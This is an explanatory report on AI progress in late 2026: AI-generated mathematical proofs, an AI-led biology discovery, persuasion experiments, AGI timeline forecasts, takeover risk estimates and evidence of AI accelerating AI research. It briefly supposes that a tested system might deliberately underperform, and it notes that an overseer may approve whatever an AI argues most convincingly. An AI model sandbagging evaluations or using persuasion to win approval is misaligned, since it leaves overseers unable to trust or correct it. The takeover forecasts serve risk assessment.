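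OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of results. They include a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which has been open since the 1940s. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for every family published, but this ratio doesn't give a success rate because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). According to the same article, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and the rest depend on human readers to check them.

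Unsolved problems make useful tests because no answer key can leak. Epoch AI has collected some from mathematicians, and Thomas Bloom runs a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But a problem on such a list may already have been solved in an obscure paper, so judges have to search the literature before crediting a model with a discovery.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results, including a proof by its model that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page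 written proof, which OpenAI had still not published.

| Claim | Checked by mid-November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | Lean accepts a proof, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that it supports the theorem | Whether the written proof is correct |
| The 722 manuscripts | Lean versions of about 42% of main results in October | Most of the rest; whether some results are new |
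| Kakeya conjecture (on rotating a needle in a small space) and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (on how fast algorithms can be) | OpenAI has released the model's output | Experts' assessment of what the results mean |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | Five physicists accept that the Lean code matches the problem | Wider review of the proof; the other half of the prize problem |

Formal acceptance takes much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but it requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *openai claims ai solved a millennium prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

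A valid proof shows that a system found something people had missed, but they may have missed it only because they hadn't put in enough work. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, where Witten sees no such groundwork, would be a better test of whether AI can go further than people.

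### Discoveries in the laboratory

Biology has no equivalent of Lean for checking discoveries. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched genetic data for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which Anthropic's system then narrowed to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside one of the enzymes. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes.

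Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Laboratory experiments may answer these questions, but a treatment would also need years of trials. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, long before anyone could know the system's value.

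Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. They had used Claude for three of those years and shared key findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre asks whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or had learned it from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work.

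The dispute over credit affects what the discovery shows about Claude's ability. If Claude worked independently, it found in 21 hours a pattern that specialists had also found, which is evidence of speed rather than of an ability beyond theirs. If it had learned about the pattern from their conversations, it may have done little more than recall it. Outside auditors could investigate by searching the training data.

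OpenAI faced a similar question about its Navier–Stokes work, which it began after hearing a rumour. It later connected the rumour to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that its staff and agents never saw the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

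### Measuring persuasion

People can measure how far someone changes other people's minds without being persuasive themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were chatting with. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

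The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 or 14 points more than the control chat. The table shows how people did.

| Human persuaders | Points shifted, compared with the control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
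| 43 of those debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The study covers only text conversations between strangers, so an experienced politician or a trusted friend might do better.

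AI's advantage came mainly from volume. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Persuasiveness doesn't prove that an AI is right, because the AI argued for whatever position it was given. Two copies of a model could persuade people of opposite answers to the same question, and they can't both be right. The number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between types of persuader, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

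If the accounts manager approves whatever the office agent explains most convincingly, she may be judging how persuasive it is rather than whether it is right. This is a serious problem for scalable oversight.

### Strategy, ethics and long-range policy

Suppose an AI system advises a government on its pension policy for the next 30 years. Nobody can run the country twice to compare the advice with the alternative, or prove that the policy is best. By the time the results are clear, the economy will have changed for many other reasons. A war game has a winner, but as Wiener warned, its rules may reward something other than what the country wants.

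Forecasting skill helps less here than the Metaculus result might suggest. A government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if it adopted that policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

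Forecasts of distant events are also hard to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI gives a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. It adds that this may be impossible to measure, because the country doesn't routinely track colds across the population. Even with perfect records, a single outcome would be weak evidence of the forecast's quality. A failure to halve is only about 1.16 times as likely under a forecast of 7% as under one of 20%.

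People disagree about which answers to ethical questions are correct. Evaluators can check whether a system gets its facts right and whether its verdict changes when they alter an irrelevant detail. But a system can pass both checks and still have bad values, since it may apply a bad principle consistently.

To support a claim that its AI gives better policy advice than any ministry, a developer would need an outside body to test it. That body would choose the questions and scoring rules in advance, have experts answer the same questions with a similar budget, and check the facts separately from how convincing the advice sounded. The developer would also have to disclose its failures as well as its successes. A mathematicians' advisory group already asks AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries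 of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. For its 722 manuscripts, OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The outside body could then move step by step towards questions that nobody can score. It could start with ordinary forecasts, then have the AI and the experts predict the results of policy trials in which a government introduces a measure in only some towns, chosen at random. If the AI kept its lead as the questions got harder and more distant, people would have some reason to trust its advice on a 30-year policy, though less if the lead shrank. A poor result would be harder to interpret because the system might be deliberately underperforming.

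## When do forecasters expect AI to match or surpass people?

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from "it already exists" to the end of this century. Much of that range comes from the wording of the questions, so a date is hard to interpret without the exact event it refers to. Nobody can yet score most of these forecasts for accuracy, because their dates lie in the future and forecasters don't all mean the same event.

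### Current forecasts of capability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's fourth survey, which it carried out in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, and published their most recent forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who registers and submits one.

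The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in October 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) emphasised that more than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* also gives the researchers' answers about when AGI will arrive.

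Other forecasts come from individuals. Hawaii Department of Labor's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026) lists a date forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) summarises the views of Redwood Research's chief scientist. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, gave his forecast to Reed. In May, The Decoder reported the forecast of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

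| Forecaster | Event | Chance or date | Method | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's panel | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | Expert panel | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Survey of 1,580 researchers | December 2024 |
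| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Same survey | December 2024 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 |
| Cybernews | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on | Exists already: 22.3% of respondents; within two years: 24.3%; in three to five years: 19.4% | Survey of 103 researchers | October 2026 |
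| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | Early 2028 | Personal forecast | Listed in June 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research; then superintelligence | Potentially 2030–31; 2032–33 | Personal forecast | August 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Superintelligence | Could arrive within two to three years | Personal forecast | June 2026 |
| Jack Clark | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 | Personal forecast | May 2026 |
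| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target | September 2026 |

OpenAI's date is a company goal rather than a neutral forecast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that OpenAI has also predicted that it might fully automate AI research within 18 months, a period that ends in the same month. His own forecast is much wider, from several months to several years. The predictions by Clark and OpenAI cover only AI research, and a system could do all of that work but still be poor at other work, such as law.

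### How the definition moves the date

To count as weakly general AI on Metaculus, a single system must pass four tests. It must hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots that imitate people. It must score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. A system could pass all four without being able to do a bookkeeper's job, whereas FRI's definition requires it to outperform nine out of ten workers in every office occupation.

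The dates for these two events, August 2028 and 2050, are more than 20 years apart, partly because the events are defined differently and partly because different people made the forecasts. Within Metaculus, the date for the harder question, which adds a robot that can assemble a model car, is about four years later than the date for the easier one.

FRI's experts give 2050 as the median year for AGI if it arrives before 2100, and their median estimate of the chance that it does is 80%. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so by their estimates AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The forecast also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which might happen some time after a system qualifies as AGI.

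AI Impacts' two dates are harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed put the second milestone 56 years after the first. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how they asked may contribute. At least one of the two forecasts, and perhaps both, was probably not carefully thought through.

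Some forecasters estimate separately when AI will match people and when it will surpass them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. In the blog's *My AI Opinions*, he separately estimates how long AI would then take to become obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four and 75% that it takes less than ten. If the two estimates are independent, there is about a one in eight chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and overtakes the geniuses within four years of arriving. He treats employers' use of AI as a third stage. One reader multiplied Alexander's figures and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030.

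Researchers' forecasts for the later stages have also changed less than their forecasts for the first. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology in general would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within two years of machines matching people at every task. The median answer in 2016 was also 20%.

Lists of famous people's predictions usually omit such distinctions. The Hawaii Department of Labor's list gives AGI predictions of 2027 for Dario Amodei, 2028 for Sam Altman, 5 to 10 years for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 5 to 20 years for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The list gives no definition of AGI that all four accepted, so they may have been predicting different things.

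### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts got its 50% dates by asking respondents for the year by which each event was as likely as not to have happened. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. These researchers may know more than most about unreleased models, but they also gain if people believe AGI is near.

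Surveys also go out of date quickly. These respondents answered 21 months before publication and before GPT-5 existed. And skill at building neural networks doesn't make someone good at predicting social and technical change decades ahead.

The Cybernews survey is much more recent, and its respondents seem to expect AGI much sooner. Adding the first three answers in the table shows that 46.6% expect AGI within two years or think it already exists, and 66% expect it within five. The median respondent therefore expects it between about 2029 and 2031. But the sample is only 103 people, so the 22.3% who think AGI exists are just 23 researchers. The definition is also easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' requirement that machines do everything better and more cheaply, so a change of opinion alone can't explain the difference between the two surveys.

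Some of the answers seem inconsistent. Only 19.4% of the respondents said that current methods are enough for AGI, fewer than said that AGI already exists. Just over half said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives a figure of 69.6% for superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who believes this can still expect AGI soon if she thinks a breakthrough is close.

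### Prediction platforms

Metaculus lets forecasters revise their predictions at any time, so its forecast dates can change within days of a new model's release. It scores forecasters once a question is settled, which rewards accuracy more than boldness. This works well for questions that close within a year or two, but a forecaster who predicts AGI for 2045 may wait two decades to be scored and has little reason to revisit the question every month.

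Precise tests make a Metaculus question easy to settle, but they can also make its date misleading. Nobody has held the Loebner Prize since 2019. AI might be able to pass all four tests for weakly general AI some time before anyone runs them on a single system and Metaculus accepts the result, so the August 2028 date partly reflects how long forecasters expect testing and acceptance to take.

### Extending a trend

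Forecasters can take a quantity that has grown steadily and calculate when it will reach some important level, instead of asking people for a date. They usually use METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the recent doubling time of these horizons at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

If the time horizon is 16 hours in spring 2026, it would have to double about five times to reach three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours. At the AI Futures Project's rate, that would take 20 to 22 months, until around the beginning of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, as in METR's early estimate, it would take almost three years, until 2029.

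In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper that gives a similar date. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that they think AI could, within two years, automate most AI research projects that take people months, if current trends continue. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) lists their evidence, including OpenAI's March 2028 target and the rising share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out. This evidence is not independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic supplied it and two of the paper's contributors work at those companies.

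The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that a particular level on it amounts to human-level ability. The data can't settle either assumption. Even a 500-hour time horizon wouldn't show whether a system could choose worthwhile research projects.

### Scenario models

A scenario model combines several such trends and describes what would follow. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025. In its month-by-month story, a company has AI that surpasses its best programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Alexander told Patel that one of their aims was simply to have a concrete scenario.

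The AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) discusses the forecasts behind the AI 2027 story. They cover the growth of time horizons, the growth of effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips), and the steps from superhuman programmers to superintelligence. The episode also discusses when time horizons become infinite, meaning that no task is too long.

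This can happen at a definite date if each doubling is quicker than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. If each takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. This small change in the assumed speedup moves the date by more than three years, and a few years of data are barely enough to test the assumption.

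A detailed scenario is useful because people can check it against events long before its final date. But detail also makes a story feel likely, even though each extra event can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true. Ten steps with a 90% chance each would all happen only about 35% of the time.

### How well have the forecasts done?

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would do well on tests. In 2022, FRI asked forecasters how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% on average and AI experts 8.6%. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, giving those forecasts Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI said recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is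 still substantially underestimating progress.

AI Impacts' respondents show the same tendency over a longer period. Their date for machines that do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in a row toward earlier dates give reason to suspect that 2042 was also too late.

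By contrast, forecasts of AGI itself have often been too early. At the end of 2024, Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system was around 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait had hardly shortened despite a year and a half of rapid progress. That forecast predates GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results, and may have changed since.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress had gone at roughly two thirds of the predicted speed. At that speed, the superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028. That would be a modest error for such a specific prediction, and much smaller than the error of anyone who didn't expect superhuman programmers until the second half of the century.

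Company leaders have a mixed record. Gizmodo's *Big tech says superintelligent AI is in sight* reports that Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. By any broad standard it was not, since the best agent that autumn could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Two other predictions could still come true. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029.

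These errors are compatible, because benchmark scores can rise much faster than the ability to do whole jobs. A model will probably pass a given test earlier than experts expect. There is no such clear correction for forecasts of when AI will be able to replace nearly every professional, because few of the predicted dates have passed, and those that have came mostly from the boldest forecasts.

### Forecasts of a takeover or catastrophe

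A takeover requires more than capability, so a person can expect superintelligence by 2030 and still think a takeover is unlikely. The table below covers only outcomes like takeover, and its rows don't all describe the same outcome.

Christiano gave numerical estimates for a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in September 2026, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his lectures two months later, he spoke of a takeover. The figures for Hinton come from Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) and Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

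| Who and when | Outcome | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4%; 15% | One year; three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" | Three years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could | About 50% | Not stated |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Ten years |
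| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | 35–40% | By 2040 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 10%; mean 18.3% | Not stated |
| Cybernews' respondents, October 2026 | A catastrophe caused by AI | At least 10%, according to more than four in ten respondents | This century |

Christiano's September figures imply that the danger grows. If nothing happens in the first year, they leave about an 11.5% chance over the next two, or roughly 6% a year. He said the figures expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model. In November, he said he had no model or comparable past events from which to calculate a number (Christiano and Wiblin). He hoped the true chance was well below 50%, because companies would not develop AI in the fastest possible way, but he thought it would remain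 "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action.

His words don't show that his estimate rose from 15% to something near 50% in two months. The 50% applies only to a course he doesn't expect, and someone could reasonably call a 15% chance of losing control of the world a high risk. But he had become more worried about one cause, a sustained speed-up in AI progress. According to Infobae, he had raised the chance of this from 50% to about two thirds, while warning that he had little confidence in the data. His views have moved a long way since 2023, when he gave advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*.

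Another figure from the lectures spread widely. InfoCom quotes Christiano, in translation, as saying that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. This is five times his 4%, but it covers a much wider range of outcomes, including collateral damage that people could eventually recover from. A cyberattack that cut off electricity and banking for months might count, even if people did not lose control permanently.

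Hinton gave his 10% figure in response to Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests the limits of the company's safety measures. On another occasion, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% and said that such numbers were "all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the threat from biological weapons, but sees no credible way for it to cause extinction soon.

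The 10% risk over ten years that Hinton found reasonable averages about 1% a year, and Christiano's September estimate of 15% over three years averages about 5% a year. Christiano's estimate is therefore about five times as high per year, although people could lose control without becoming extinct.

The survey result depends on whether a writer cites the median or the mean. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 10%, but about a quarter gave at least 25%, which raised the mean to 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that earlier survey and reported the view that such speculation distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. That view is about priorities, so the 10% could be right even if people should worry more about discrimination. A stronger reason for caution is that respondents spent only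 a few minutes estimating something unprecedented and had nothing to check their answers against.

These forecasts can't be tested quickly either. Reaching September 2027 without a loss of control would only slightly favor a forecast of 4% over one of 20%, because that outcome is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower forecast. And because Christiano's estimates depend on what companies and governments do, a year without a loss of control could mean that he was wrong about the danger or that people slowed down in time.

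## Why do experts disagree about how near it is?

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still expect it to arrive decades apart, mostly because they disagree on four questions: whether AI will speed up its own development, whether computing power can keep growing, whether current methods lack something essential, and whether good test results carry over to messy real-world work.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

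I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Better AI systems are better at research, which speeds up progress, but progress also slows as discoveries get harder, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

A simple model combines the two effects in one number, *d*, which is the gain from better AI researchers minus the loss from harder problems. If *A* is the ability of AI systems and *k* is a constant, then

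growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^*d*

The growth rate is the percentage by which *A* rises each month. Whenever *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^*d*, so the next doubling takes 2^(−*d*) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *d* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 23 months |
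| 0 | 100% | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 81 months |

Ten doublings multiply *A* by about 1,000. The top and bottom rows end almost five years apart, but they are hard to tell apart early on because the second doubling takes 3.5 months in one and 4.6 in the other. If *d* stayed at 0.2, *A* would become infinite after 31 months. That is impossible, so *d* must eventually fall. Experts disagree about how far AI will get before it does.

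Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out a fuller version in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that for progress to keep speeding up without extra people or chips (*d* above zero), each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, that compounds to a 4.3-fold gain, compared with the 11-fold gain that self-sustaining acceleration would need. By this estimate *d* is still negative, though Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger.

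Their threshold is very uncertain. It assumes that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Another estimate they cite is a tenth. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the acceleration is already sustaining itself. A different correction raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes and achieving less per unit.

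An acceleration could also start and then stop. An AI researcher with a hundred ideas a day still needs chips to test them, and about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a piece of software already uses a chip at half its full speed, better code can at most double that speed. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors reviewed such bottlenecks. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

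### How much AI research AI already does

Company statements on this subject seem to conflict partly because people mean different things by recursive self-improvement. The METR note lists writers who use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, and others who require growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version as AI that can build its own successor. The weakest kind of feedback began years ago. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that today's systems were not capable of the full version but might be before long.

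Several measures track the stages in between. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart of what its researchers spend on AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures on code and productivity. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the most recent estimates by Anthropic's staff.

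| Measure | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026; 26% in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher | Near $0 a day in February 2026; about $600 in late August | Counts what goes in, not what comes out |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Rose about eightfold from 2024 to spring 2026 | More code may not mean better models |
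| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI | About 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview; about 12 times with Anthropic's best internal model | Informal, and people judge this badly |

All four have risen steeply, but none of them measures how much sooner the next model arrives. Results are less impressive when AI works alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The test covered only two papers, and stronger models have come out since.

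METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 would pay people for an improvement of about 4%. Each AI model could also spend $10,000, but the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

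*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it quickly picks them clean and then adds little. A new model with a longer reach would bring another burst of progress, and a few bursts close together could look like a lasting acceleration.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

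The best evidence about the speed of progress itself comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times the old rate without that assistance.

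The philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast if we allow for that jump. When Mythos Preview was new, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be a one-off jump, chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR's figure also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, which fits the catching-up explanation.

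thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos. But METR also saw scores for three stronger models that Anthropic has not released, and these continue the steeper line. That is a good reply to Ord, though outsiders can't examine it fully. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details could help competitors go faster and conceded that their absence makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

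AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which were trained with a new method that people had developed.

Anthropic has changed its position since August, when its risk report put the speed-up below the twofold threshold in its safety policy. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain.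 The next day it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

METR's report changed some forecasts considerably. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August he had put superintelligence in 2032 or 2033, but he now says the report moved his estimate a long way towards one to two years. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, because of METR's result and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about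 a month. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, though such a claim needs wide review.

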